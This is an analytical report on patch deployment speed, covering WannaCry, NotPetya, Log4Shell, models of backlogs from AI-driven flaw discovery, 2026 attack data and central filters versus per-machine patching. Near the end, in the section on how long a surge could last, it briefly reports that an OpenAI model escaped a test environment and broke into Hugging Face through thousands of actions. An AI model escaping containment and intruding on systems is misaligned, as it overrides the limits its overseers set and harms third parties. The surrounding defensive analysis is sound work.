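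| Date in 2017 | Days after patch | Event | Coverage from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March | 3 | First alert to the English health service | 7% |
| 14 April | 31 | NotPetya's makers are already inside a Ukrainian software company | 51% |
| 28 April | 45 | Second alert to the health service | 65% |
| 12 May | 59 | WannaCry | 74% |
| 27 June | 105 | NotPetya | 91% |

The US National Security Agency had developed EternalBlue for its own use, and the Shadow Brokers' leak in April made it available to everyone at once. This affected the attackers' curve much as an open-weight release does.

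### WannaCry

WannaCry was a worm that carried ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to restore them. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) is the best account of one victim, the National Health Service (NHS) in England.

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and related services. It locked staff out of devices at 34 of them. The other 46 were not infected but still lost services, for instance because they shut down their own email as a precaution or relied on records held by an infected trust. A count of unpatched machines leaves out this kind of harm. The worm also infected 595 general practices. NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

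Two days after Microsoft released the patch for the flaw WannaCry later exploited, CISA's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017) urged administrators to install it. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT systems, sent its first alert a day later and repeated it two weeks before the attack. But the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether trusts had acted, and NHS Digital could not order them to. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

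Some machines could not have been patched before the attack. About 5% of the health service's computers and medical equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing patches. Some of these were scanners with XP built in, which only the manufacturer could update. This put the coverage ceiling at roughly 95%. Microsoft issued a patch for XP immediately after the attack, so the ceiling had depended partly on Microsoft's support policy and could have been higher in March.

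Windows XP was nevertheless a minor part of the problem. NHS Digital told the auditors that most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched in March. The formula gives a similar answer. With a 30-day half-life and a 95% ceiling, coverage on day 59 is 71%. Replacing every XP machine would raise it to 74%, while cutting the half-life to 15 days would raise it to 89%.

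Real coverage was probably lower than any of these figures. By the evening of 14 May, two days after the attack began, 44% of general practices had applied the necessary patches. That share, which includes patches IT suppliers rushed out over the weekend, corresponds to a half-life of about 73 days. It counts practices, each of which may have many computers, so it is only a rough guide to the share of machines patched. Still, it suggests that the illustrative 30 days is too short for this part of the health service.

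Coverage of 74% would have contained WannaCry only if R, the number of new infections per infected machine without any patching, was below about 3.9. Nobody has a good estimate of R outside the laboratory, but the worm plainly spread despite whatever coverage existed. If R had been 20, defenders would have needed 95% coverage. The formula without a ceiling reaches that level on day 130, more than two months after WannaCry and about three and a half weeks after NotPetya.

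R was probably higher in large organisations, where one infected computer could reach many others. Of the 34 infected trusts, 23 employed more staff than the median trust. Some trusts told the auditors that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows. Larger trusts may therefore have needed higher coverage and found it harder to achieve.

The auditors point out that properly managed internet-facing firewalls would have protected trusts whether or not they had installed the patch. Trusts could also have disconnected old scanners from the rest of the network, although hospital staff would then have had to carry results by hand.

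A **kill switch**, a mechanism in WannaCry's own code that could turn it off, limited the damage. Infected machines tried to contact a particular internet domain, and on the evening of 12 May a security researcher activated the switch, after which WannaCry stopped locking devices. The few hours before that seem to have mattered, since 29 of the 34 infected trusts were in two health service regions that NHS England believes the worm reached earlier in the day. Over the next four months, a further 92 organisations contacted the domain. Some were probably running security checks, but others may have caught the worm after it had become harmless. The recorded damage therefore understates how exposed the health service was on day 59.

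### NotPetya

Defenders had more time to patch before NotPetya than before WannaCry. When NotPetya struck on 27 June, the patch was 105 days old and WannaCry had been in the news for six weeks. Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* (2018) describes an organisation that NotPetya infected throughout, even though 97% of its computers were patched.

The NotPetya attackers, whom the US and British governments identified as the Russian military, got in through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian businesses used to file taxes. CISA's *Petya Ransomware* dates their access to the program's development systems to 14 April or earlier. They delivered the malware through M.E.Doc's updates, so a company could receive it by keeping its software current, as security advice recommends. The malware reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices.

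Once on a computer, NotPetya copied the credentials of anyone logged in, including administrators. It then used them with Windows' ordinary remote-management tools to start itself on other machines. The March patch did not prevent this, because a patched computer still accepts a valid administrator's login. NotPetya also carried EternalBlue and a related exploit for machines without the patch. It then restarted each computer and encrypted its disk. It displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had built no working way to match a payment to a key, so its purpose was evidently destruction.

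Both CISA and Microsoft found that NotPetya spread mostly through stolen credentials. Microsoft thinks this is probably because so many organisations had rushed to install the patch after WannaCry. That may be part of the reason, but NotPetya was also designed to try the exploits against a machine only if its other methods had failed (Microsoft, 2017). Stolen credentials would therefore have accounted for much of the spread even if nobody had patched since May.

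The worm threshold can account for attacks that get past a patch by including e, the share of attempts that a patched machine resists. Each infected machine then infects R × (1 − e × c) others, where c is patch coverage and R is the number it would infect if no machines were patched. If the patch stops every attempt (e = 1), 97% coverage stops any worm with an R below 33. If stolen credentials give access to half of the patched machines (e = 0.5), the same coverage fails to stop a worm with an R of 2. Where one administrator's password gives access to every computer in the company, e is close to zero once the malware captures that password, and patching the last 3% would have made little difference.

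The defense failed because defenders measured their coverage against only one of the attack's two routes, not because of the half-life. Microsoft recommends focusing on preventing credential theft, since companies need remote management to run their own networks and cannot simply disable it.

*Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (2019) argues for dividing networks into sections with firewalls between them. It considers the poisoned update close to impossible to defend against, but holds that the Danish shipping company Maersk could have confined the attack to its Ukrainian business. That is easier to say in hindsight, because a shipping company's offices need to exchange data all day. Still, Maersk could restore major parts of its central login system only because a power failure had kept one office offline during the attack, which supports the case for dividing networks.

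Damage estimates for NotPetya vary with what they count.

The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage is $10 billion. Xanni (2018) quotes the magazine Wired, which attributes the figure to a White House assessment confirmed by Tom Bossert, formerly President Trump's homeland security adviser. The official statement of February 2018, reported by Insurance Journal (2018), gave no figure more precise than billions of dollars. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) attributes an estimate of about $10 billion to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, but this may well be the same estimate repeated rather than a separate calculation.

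Two other studies add up the losses of individual victims. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, used company filings and news reports to identify eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, then estimated the profits lost by those companies' customers, who were not infected but could not get deliveries or supplies. Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, added up insurance data and published losses to see how much of the $10 billion he could trace.

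| What the estimate covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All damage worldwide | over $10 billion | White House assessment, quoted by Xanni |
| Costs reported by eight listed companies | $1.8 billion (sum of their figures) | Crosignani and colleagues |
| Profits lost by those companies' customers | $7.3 billion | Crosignani and colleagues |
| Losses traceable to known victims | $4.9 billion | Irregular Warfare Initiative |

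The two amounts from Crosignani and colleagues add up to $9.1 billion, which is close to the White House figure, but the match may be a coincidence because nobody has published what the White House counted. Estimates for individual victims also differ. Crosignani and colleagues put the costs at $670 million for the drug maker Merck and $400 million for the delivery company FedEx, while Johansmeyer puts them at $1.7 billion and $1 billion. Total damage of several billion dollars is well supported, and $10 billion is plausible, though only about half of it is documented.

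Each set of figures is a problem for the simple harm sum, which treats every exposed machine alike. Merck and FedEx account for almost three fifths of the costs that the eight companies reported, and the customers' losses were four times as large as the direct losses. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most. An average coverage figure for Windows computers does not show which companies disrupt many others when they stop operating.

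### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free Java library that records what a program is doing, such as who tried to log in. Developers have built it into thousands of other packages. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a feature that let Log4j look up information elsewhere while writing a record. An attacker could abuse this by sending a program text that it would record, for example as a user name. The text made Log4j fetch and run code from the attacker's server.

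The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) reconstructed what happened when someone noticed.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reports the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j |
| 29–30 November | Developers propose fixes on a public website |
| 1 December | Earliest known use of the exploit, apparently a test of the engineer's own demonstration |
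| 6 December | A trial version containing the fix appears |
| 9 December | A Chinese security company posts a partly hidden picture of an exploit; reports of attacks follow on Twitter |
| 10 December | Apache releases version 2.15.0 to everybody |
| 14, 18 and 28 December | Apache releases three more versions to fix newly found flaws |

Apache took 16 days from the private report to a public release, which is quick for volunteers, but a proposed fix was publicly readable for the last 11 of those days. The Board considers it a reasonable hypothesis that the security company, or someone connected to it, found the flaw by studying the trial version, though it could not confirm this. If so, Log4Shell was an early and expensive example of the patch gap.

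Attacks on Log4Shell began at about the same time as defenders started installing the fix, so under the deadline model, no realistic patching half-life could have protected most systems from the first wave. One technology company saw a jump in scanning within two hours of disclosure. Five days after disclosure, Cloudflare was recording 400 exploitation attempts a second. Security researchers were sending many of the probes, and defenders often couldn't tell the researchers from attackers.

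The slowest part of the response was finding the library. Nobody had a list of Log4j's users or of the products that contained it. Many products included it indirectly, through several layers of dependencies, where ordinary scanning tools often missed it. Some suppliers now provide a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, which ought to solve this problem. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that used such lists, and none reported finding a vulnerable copy with one. The lists differed in format and often lacked version numbers.

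One US government department spent 33,000 hours responding to Log4Shell, about 16 years of work for one full-time employee. Organisations that did well already knew where they used Log4j. Others deleted the faulty component by hand, filtered suspicious traffic or took systems off the network while they waited for fixes from their suppliers.

The deadline formula starts the half-life on the day a patch comes out, which assumes every owner knows which machines to update. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that owners find half of the remaining copies every 60 days and that each copy, once found, gets the patch with a half-life of 30 days. They reach 95% coverage on day 318, compared with day 130 if they had known every location. Even if they patched each copy as soon as they found it, they wouldn't reach 95% until day 259. Copies that nobody ever finds also lower the maximum coverage they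 can reach.

An administrator who installed Log4j version 2.15.0 on the first day had to update again on 14 December, because researchers had found another way to run code through the software. Two more updates followed before the end of the year. The share of systems with all known flaws fixed fell back to zero three times in 18 days. The Board heard of confusion, "patching fatigue" and delays to other security work.

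In July 2022 the Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. This forecast is hard to test because download counts for old versions do not show how many are running, and internet scans miss copies inside company networks. The lack of a list of installations, which slowed the response, also prevents an accurate count of the vulnerable copies that remain. The Board's reasoning is still sound, because an overlooked copy will usually stay in use until someone replaces the whole product.

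The Board was surprised to find that exploitation was generally below what many experts had predicted. It learned of ransomware cases and of intruders mining cryptocurrency on victims' computers, but of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. The true level of exploitation may be higher, because victims had little obligation to report attacks and many did not record them. Even so, December 2021 suggests that low coverage does not always lead to disaster. There were probably too few capable attackers to follow up on so many open systems. Log4Shell made it easy to enter a server, but attackers still needed people and time to work out what the server was and make money from it. Log4Shell is therefore strong evidence that deployment can fail, but weaker evidence of how much damage such a failure does.

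### Flaws that did less harm

WannaCry, NotPetya and Log4Shell are famous failures, and looking only at them can make patching seem hopeless. Most flaws have no known attack, so slow patching probably does no harm in most cases. A fair test would compare these three with a flaw that defenders feared just as much.

BlueKeep was a flaw in the remote-desktop feature of older Windows versions. Microsoft warned in May 2019 that a worm could use it to spread as WannaCry had. It released patches for Windows XP at the start, whereas with WannaCry it had done so only after the attack began. No such worm appeared, but attackers eventually used the flaw to install cryptocurrency-mining software, often crashing the machines.

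Attackers were slower with BlueKeep. EternalBlue was a finished tool when it leaked about a month after the patch, whereas a public BlueKeep exploit that could take over a machine took nearly four months to appear and was unreliable. With a 30-day half-life, patch coverage by then would have been about 93%. The defenders' speed does not obviously explain the difference, since internet scans that summer still found hundreds of thousands of vulnerable machines.

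Defenders can speed up patching themselves, as they appear to have done in the six weeks between WannaCry and NotPetya. If Microsoft is right that emergency patching made NotPetya rely more on stolen credentials, many organisations closed the EternalBlue route in those weeks, after leaving it open for the previous two months. The patch had not changed, but they now had proof of the danger, managers willing to accept interruptions and, in the English health service, a deadline. On the day of WannaCry, NHS England told organisations that had escaped the attack to confirm by midnight that they had installed the patch.

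Central orders also played a part in the response to Log4Shell. CISA gave civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw. Israel's cyber directorate told the Board that it had closed the vulnerability relatively quickly because it had assigned staff to critical infrastructure organisations. That is the directorate's assessment of its own work, but it fits the Board's wider finding that organisations that had prepared before December 2021 responded faster than those that had not.

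Defenders can still use deadlines and preparation, but they may no longer benefit from slow exploit development, as they did with BlueKeep, because AI models can now turn many patches into exploits within hours or days. If attackers were ready for the next BlueKeep after two days instead of four months, defenders with a 30-day half-life would have less than 5% coverage.

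## Will attacks surge before software is hardened?

WannaCry, NotPetya and Log4Shell each drew attention to a handful of flaws, whereas AI models now find flaws by the thousand. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November 2026 that AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever, but also means Britain faces a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months.

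On the hopeful view, AI will eventually leave software with far fewer flaws, but it will first reveal old ones faster than people can fix them. A **transitional surge** is a temporary rise in exploitable flaws or successful attacks during that first period. In simple models, its length depends mainly on how many new flaws developers add and how many flaws people can fix, and much less on how fast AI finds them.

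### Can old software run out of flaws?

The hopeful view assumes that old software contains a limited number of flaws and that searching can find them all. It also assumes that developers will catch most flaws in new code before releasing it.

Researchers disputed the first assumption long before AI could search code. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Rescorla found little sign that programs were running out of flaws after years of searching. He reasoned that if the stock of flaws is that large, attackers are unlikely to find the same one as a friendly researcher, so publishing it may mostly endanger people who have not patched. Ozment and Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006), which followed the operating system OpenBSD for seven and a half years. Reports of flaws in its original code became rarer, but slowly. Even in a project known for its attention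 to security, the first half of those flaws took more than two and a half years to be reported.

AI probably weakens Rescorla's case for leaving flaws alone. A model can search old code much faster than a volunteer can, so the supply of undiscovered flaws should run out sooner. Attackers with similar models are also more likely to find the same flaws, so leaving a flaw unpublished is riskier than it was in 2005.

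The second assumption is harder to judge because developers can use AI to find flaws in new code before release, but they can also use it to write more code. If a company releases three times as much code and its checks remove half of the flaws, it still adds 1.5 times as many flaws as before.

### How a backlog rises and falls

The simplest model has two groups of flaws: those that nobody has found, and a backlog of known flaws that nobody has fixed. Each month,

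found = share found per month × undiscovered flaws

change in undiscovered flaws = new flaws − found

change in backlog = found − fixed

Maintainers can fix only a limited number of flaws each month. Suppose developers add 10 flaws a month to a collection of programs, and researchers find 1% of the undiscovered ones each month. The number of undiscovered flaws then settles at 1,000, of which researchers find 10 a month. If maintainers can fix 20 a month, there is no backlog.

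AI now raises the share found to 10% a month. Researchers report 100 flaws in the first month and maintainers fix 20, leaving a backlog of 80. The number found each month falls as the old stock shrinks, but it stays above 20 until month 21, when the backlog peaks at 592. Maintainers don't clear it until month 90, seven and a half years after the start. The table shows this case and three variations, all with invented numbers.

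| Case | New flaws a month | Fixes a month | Peak backlog | Backlog cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up finding only | 10 | 20 | 592, in month 21 | month 90 |
| Maintainers also fix twice as many | 10 | 40 | 288, in month 11 | month 29 |
| Checks catch 90% of new flaws before release | 1 | 20 | 503, in month 16 | month 52 |
| Developers release many more flaws | 25 | 20 | none; 1,200 in month 90 and rising | never |

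Dividing the number of old flaws maintainers must fix by their spare throughput gives a good estimate of how long the backlog lasts. In the first row, the undiscovered stock eventually falls from 1,000 to 100, and maintainers can fix 10 more flaws a month than developers add, so clearing the other 900 takes 90 months. Spare throughput matters more than total throughput. Doubling the total from 20 to 40 flaws a month triples spare throughput from 10 to 30, which is why the backlog in the second row is so much shorter. If researchers instead found 20% of undiscovered flaws a month, the backlog would peak higher, at 768, but last only five months longer.

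The total number of unfixed flaws falls throughout the first row, and is down from 1,000 to about 790 by the time the backlog peaks. The software is getting safer in that sense, and only the number of known, unfixed flaws surges. That surge does harm if attackers also learn of those flaws, either from published fixes or by searching with their own models.

In this example, defenders could avoid a backlog by finding only 2% of flaws a month, which maintainers could always keep up with. Some open-source maintainers have in effect asked for slower finding. This is sensible while attackers can't search the code as well as defenders can, but once attackers can, slower finding leaves flaws for them to find first.

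### Backlogs in a connected company

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models each system in a company as having its own pool of undiscovered flaws and its own backlog of discovered ones. New code, updated libraries and configuration mistakes keep adding flaws to the pools. Flaws leave a pool when somebody finds them, or when engineers simplify, replace or retire the code that contains them. Flaws removed through these code changes never enter the backlog, so they don't use up remediation throughput.

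A backlog starts to form when AI multiplies discovery by more than

critical speed-up = remediation throughput / flaws needing action that people would find without AI

In the example above, the critical speed-up is 20 / 10, so anything beyond a doubling creates a backlog. The backlog is temporary if, over the long run, fewer flaws needing action arrive than maintainers can fix. The first three rows of the table exceed the critical speed-up but meet this long-run condition, so their surges are temporary. The fourth row exceeds the critical speed-up and does not meet the long-run condition, so its surge lasts.

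Faghani adds that a flood of reports makes people worse at choosing what to fix first. When reports exceed what staff can assess, the quality of their decisions falls to

quality = 1 / (1 + s × (load − 1))

where load is the number of reports divided by the number staff can handle, and s is how badly overload affects them. With an s of 1, three times as many reports as staff can handle reduces quality to a third. The model divides exposure by quality, so the same backlog then counts for three times as much. The exact formula is a guess, but the effect is plausible, especially if many AI-written reports overstate how serious a flaw is, as Garrity found.

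In the model, an intruder can also move between systems, more easily where the backlog is larger. As with worms, an intrusion spreads if the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of connections is too high relative to the speed of clean-up. A growing backlog raises that eigenvalue, so a network that can contain an intrusion now may be unable to later, even if its connections haven't changed.

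Faghani simulated 260 systems over 70 time steps, with discovery up to ten times faster than normal. Backlogs and break-ins grew as discovery sped up. The table shows the results for discovery at eight times the normal speed on a network with a few highly connected hubs. The risk score weights compromised systems by their importance.

| Defence | Backlog per system | Risk score | Steps until a fifth of the network is compromised, by importance |
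|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the remediation throughput | 0.33 | 0.66 | 2.4 |
| Connections weakened by 60% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 1.8 |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.62 | 2.4 |

Faghani concludes that on networks with hubs, dividing the network can reduce risk more than faster fixing. The simulation results suggest the opposite. Doubling fixing throughput gave a lower risk score than weakening connections, and doing both was only slightly better than faster fixing alone. The settings are also so harsh for defenders that attackers take a fifth of the network within the first three of 70 steps, whatever the defenders do. Faghani invented the inputs and offers the results only as a qualitative check, so the two conditions for a backlog are more useful than the simulated scores.

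### Attackers who gather around open flaws

Unlike the models discussed so far, which count flaws, the models by Cosandal and colleagues count attacks. In their main model, the average number of attacks per flaw has no limit once attackers multiply faster than defenders can discover or patch flaws.

Suppose the number of attackers on each open flaw doubles every week, while the number of open flaws halves every two weeks. After two weeks, half the flaws remain, but each has four times as many attackers, so the total number of attackers has doubled. After four weeks, it has quadrupled. The few flaws that stay open longest therefore account for more and more of the attacks, and the average number of attacks per flaw has no limit. If flaws closed faster than attackers multiplied, the total would shrink.

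New flaws slow patching down because flaws wait in a queue. If a team can patch one flaw a day and 0.8 new ones arrive each day, it has spare capacity for only 0.2 a day. In the standard queueing model that Cosandal and colleagues use, a flaw then waits an average of 1 / 0.2, or five days, from joining the queue to having a patch, although writing each patch takes only one day.

A fixed budget is best split so that the discovery rate equals the spare patching rate, because the two delays add up:

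average life of a flaw = 1 / discovery rate + 1 / spare patching rate

In one simulation by Cosandal and colleagues, the two rates must sum to 0.4. If time is measured in days, an equal split of 0.2 and 0.2 gives flaws an average life of 5 + 5 = 10 days, while a split of 0.3 and 0.1 gives 3.3 + 10 = 13.3 days. The equal split can also withstand attackers who multiply at any rate below 0.2, compared with 0.1 for the unequal split. Cosandal and colleagues prove that the equal split leaves the fewest flaws open at every age, so it is best however attackers behave, provided that attacks don't affect how quickly defenders respond.

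Their formula for expected attacks also covers smaller speed-ups than the doubling in their main example.

| Speed-up of both sides | Attackers' growth | Discovery rate | Spare patching rate | Expected attacks per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| 1.25 times | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 18 |
| 1.5 times | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 34 |
| 2 times | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | unlimited |
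| 2 times, with defensive effort split equally | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 4 |

A modest equal speed-up halves the number of attacks. Beyond a factor of about 1.67, attackers multiply faster than defenders can discover flaws, and the expected number of attacks grows without limit. In the last row, total defensive effort is the same as in the row above, but expected attacks fall to about four. Defence fails in the example because too much of the effort goes into patching.

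In 2026, AI mostly finds flaws faster than people fix them, so the rule of equal rates would favour spending on repair. The rule assumes that a unit of discovery takes as many resources as a unit of patching. This is unlikely when a model can search code overnight and a hospital has few hours in which to install updates.

The example also keeps the arrival rate of new flaws constant at 0.8. If AI doubled that rate too, an equal split would give defenders only 0.45 for each of the two rates. Attackers grow at 0.55, so no division of the budget would be enough. As in the simpler backlog model, the result depends heavily on whether AI adds flaws to new code or keeps them out.

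In this model, writing exploits faster can reduce the total number of attacks, because each attacker leaves after using the flaw and so spends less time attracting others. That assumption may describe a small group of specialists, but it does not fit a published exploit, which keeps attracting users after its author has moved on.

Cosandal and colleagues model a steady state, in which flaws enter the queue at the rate developers create them. During a transitional surge, older flaws that had accumulated also enter the queue, so the paper's figures probably understate the number of attacks.

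### Have attacks risen in 2026?

Software makers are fixing more flaws. Oracle patched 1,449 in its July 2026 update, compared with 309 a year earlier, and Microsoft fixed a record 622 that month, according to The Next Web. Microsoft credited AI for its increase. Horne said that Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand in October. The extra fixes help clear the makers' backlogs, but they leave administrators, many of whom were already falling behind, with more patches to install.

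The best figures on both flaws and exploitation come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, summarises its findings:

| Monthly count | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) |
| Flaws exploited | 10.5 (2025 average) | 18 (January–August 2026 average) |
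| Of these, zero-days | 8 | 11, including 22 in August |

Exploited n-days, calculated by subtracting zero-days from all exploited flaws, rose from about 2.5 a month to 7, which accounts for roughly three fifths of the total increase. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and published exploit code, which fits the experiments on Firefox and Windows. Zero-days contributed more than one might infer from the summary in Greig (2026), in *Google*, though much of their increase came in August. Without August, they would have averaged about nine a month.

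Google counted 127 exploited flaws in 2025, while VulnCheck counted 884, so the totals depend heavily on what each company can see and what it accepts as proof. VulnCheck's count also grew far more slowly in the first half of 2026, but its data also show that attacks are coming sooner. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that half of exploited flaws now have their first confirmed attack within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 a year earlier.

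AI-found flaws can be serious. Half of the AI-found flaws that Google identified let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their AI agents at targets such as critical infrastructure. One agent, built by the company Hacktron AI, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software without human help. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more followed within a week. A transitional surge would happen this way, with attackers exploiting flaws that defenders had found. But Google calls such cases an early indicator, and VulnCheck found confirmed attacks on only 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws.

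A count of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of harm. The PaperCut campaign broke into hundreds of systems but adds at most two flaws to the count, while a flaw that a spy uses against a single embassy would add one.

On 22 September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted record levels of patching without a comparable rise in attacks. Officials still saw no matching rise in exploitation when Horne spoke on 3 November. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but gave no numbers, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency may have needed time to recognise the rise, or it may have been counting something broader than the exploitation of software flaws.

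The NCSC's account differs from the theory because the attackers are using familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs. They combine freely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models, and ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. A backlog of newly found flaws is therefore probably not the main cause so far. AI has made it easier to search for mistakes that attackers previously overlooked, and vendors would not fix mistakes like a forgotten key by clearing their backlogs.

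The most striking numbers come from Japan, where companies must report breaches of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com Staff, 2026) gives the number of reports of unauthorised access, and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) adds the September figure.

| Period | Reports |
|---|---|
| April 2025–March 2026 | 1,256, or about 105 a month |
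| April–June 2026 | under 200 a month |
| September 2026 | 303 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 |

The daily rate of breach reports in early October was about five times that of September. These reports are better evidence of harm than any count of software flaws, because they record actual breaches. But the number of reports can rise much faster than the number of attacks, because one break-in at a cloud provider may affect many of its customers. On 13 November attackers breached KARTE, a service run by Plaid, and exposed data from about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026). If each company filed a report, that attack would produce more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October.

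A private survey cited by Jiji Press counted 237 breaches in November. Of these, 52 involved outside services, up from fewer than 10 a month until the summer. Shared providers therefore explain part of the surge, though most of the breaches in the survey were of other kinds. The survey and the regulator count differently, so the survey's lower total for November does not mean that attacks had eased. The Japanese figures also do not show how many attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are thought to involve it.

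Attacks are very likely rising, based on the 2026 data, and AI is likely contributing. The data don't yet show that the rise is temporary, and they link it much more strongly to cheap automated searches for old mistakes than to newly discovered flaws.

### How long could a surge last?

Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, expects a short surge in attacks. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, he argues that attackers have an opening while slow, bureaucratic organisations adopt AI defences, after which defenders gain a lasting advantage. He reasons that AI is good at recognising patterns, which helps defenders spot intruders, but poor at the deception and creativity that important attacks require. When an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, it took 17,600 actions in four days, and Hugging Face's own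 AI agents detected it almost at once.

On this argument, a surge could end long before defenders clear the backlog, because they would catch intruders who got in through unpatched flaws. The NCSC agrees that current attack software is easy to detect, but warns that later versions may be stealthier. Maschmeyer's claim about creativity is less convincing, since the same OpenAI model found an unknown flaw by itself. Mass attacks also don't need much deception. The PaperCut agents broke in within seconds, so detection would have been of little use unless it triggered an automatic response. Maschmeyer expects small and medium-sized businesses to be the most attractive targets, and they are also likely to adopt such defences last.

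The NCSC is more cautious. Its *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, thinks AI will favour attackers at least in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. A hospital can't risk an agent crashing its own servers, whereas an attacker whose agent crashes a stranger's server can move on to the next one. Google's analysts expect AI-assisted exploitation to keep growing in the short to medium term. None of these forecasts gives a date, and nobody has measured how many undiscovered flaws remain well enough to calculate one.

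Automated repair could shorten a surge considerably if it speeds up every step through to installing the patch. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the 2026 patch volumes suggest that large software makers can already increase their output several times over. But volunteer projects still need someone to review each AI-written fix, and customers still need to install it. If patches are written five times faster but installed no faster, most of the backlog will become patches that customers have yet to install.

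Rewriting software in memory-safe languages, as Xiao and colleagues propose, would reduce the number of undiscovered flaws without using any throughput. In the first example, eliminating 2% of the undiscovered flaws each month would clear the backlog in month 66 instead of month 90. Eliminating 0.5% a month, which would still be ambitious for most old software, would clear it in month 83.

Developers can get much of the benefit of memory-safe languages by using them only for new code. In Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Vander Stoep and Rebert report that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, although Google left most of the old code in place. These flaws are concentrated in recently written code, so changing the language of new code quickly reduces the number of flaws being introduced. The decline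 still took five years at a company that controls its own software, which suggests that the method will do more to prevent a permanent backlog of flaws than to shorten a surge in attacks that has already begun.

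## Are defences at central points faster than defences on every machine?

Defenders can also shorten a surge by protecting many systems with one action, without waiting for each owner to act. A **chokepoint defence** is installed at a few central points that many systems depend on, such as a filter at a network company that carries traffic for thousands of websites. An **endpoint defence**, like most patches, must be installed on each system. Chokepoint defences are much faster, and in several recent emergencies they were running before the flaw became public. But each one covers only the systems behind it, attackers get around some of them, and a mistake in one can reach all the systems behind it as quickly as a fix would.

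Defences at central points are faster because they require fewer decisions. *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that after the PHP flaws became public in October 2026, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, Red Hat and others published separate advisories while vendors checked their products. Each vendor's customers then had to decide when to act, whereas a filter needs a decision from only one company. The number of decisions matters more than where the code runs. A browser that updates itself changes the code on every machine, but only its maker decides, so in a timing model it behaves much like a chokepoint defence.

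### What a filter adds to patching

In the deadline formula, a filter has a half-life close to zero and a low ceiling. Coverage reaches the operator's share of systems on the first day and then stops growing. Cloudflare, for example, carries traffic for about a fifth of websites by the usual estimate, and allowing more time does not extend its filter to the rest.

Suppose a filter covers a share s of systems and blocks a share b of the attempts against them, while all owners patch with a half-life of h. The share of attempts that succeed on day t is

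success(t) = (1 − s × b) × 2^(−t/h)

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a filter covers 40% of systems from the first day and blocks 80% of attempts, and patching has a 30-day half-life. The table shows the share of attempts that fail.

| Day | Patching alone | Filter alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 32% | 32% |
| 7 | 15% | 32% | 42% |
| 30 | 50% | 32% | 66% |
| 60 | 75% | 32% | 83% |
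| 130 | 95% | 32% | 97% |

The filter helps most at the start. If attackers have an exploit after one day, 34% of their attempts fail, compared with 2% without the filter. It helps much less later on, moving the day when 95% of attempts fail only from day 130 to day 113.

Those 17 days would be 56 if the half-life were 100 days, because the filter removes 32% of the exposure however slowly owners patch. Delaying the attackers, by contrast, helps quick patchers most. A filter therefore does more than a delay for the slowly patched machines that account for most of the harm, provided they are behind one.

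The formula treats each attempt as a separate attacker who gives up after one failure, but AI agents make it easy to retry. If an attacker tries three different versions of the exploit and each has a 20% chance of passing the filter, at least one gets through 49% of the time.

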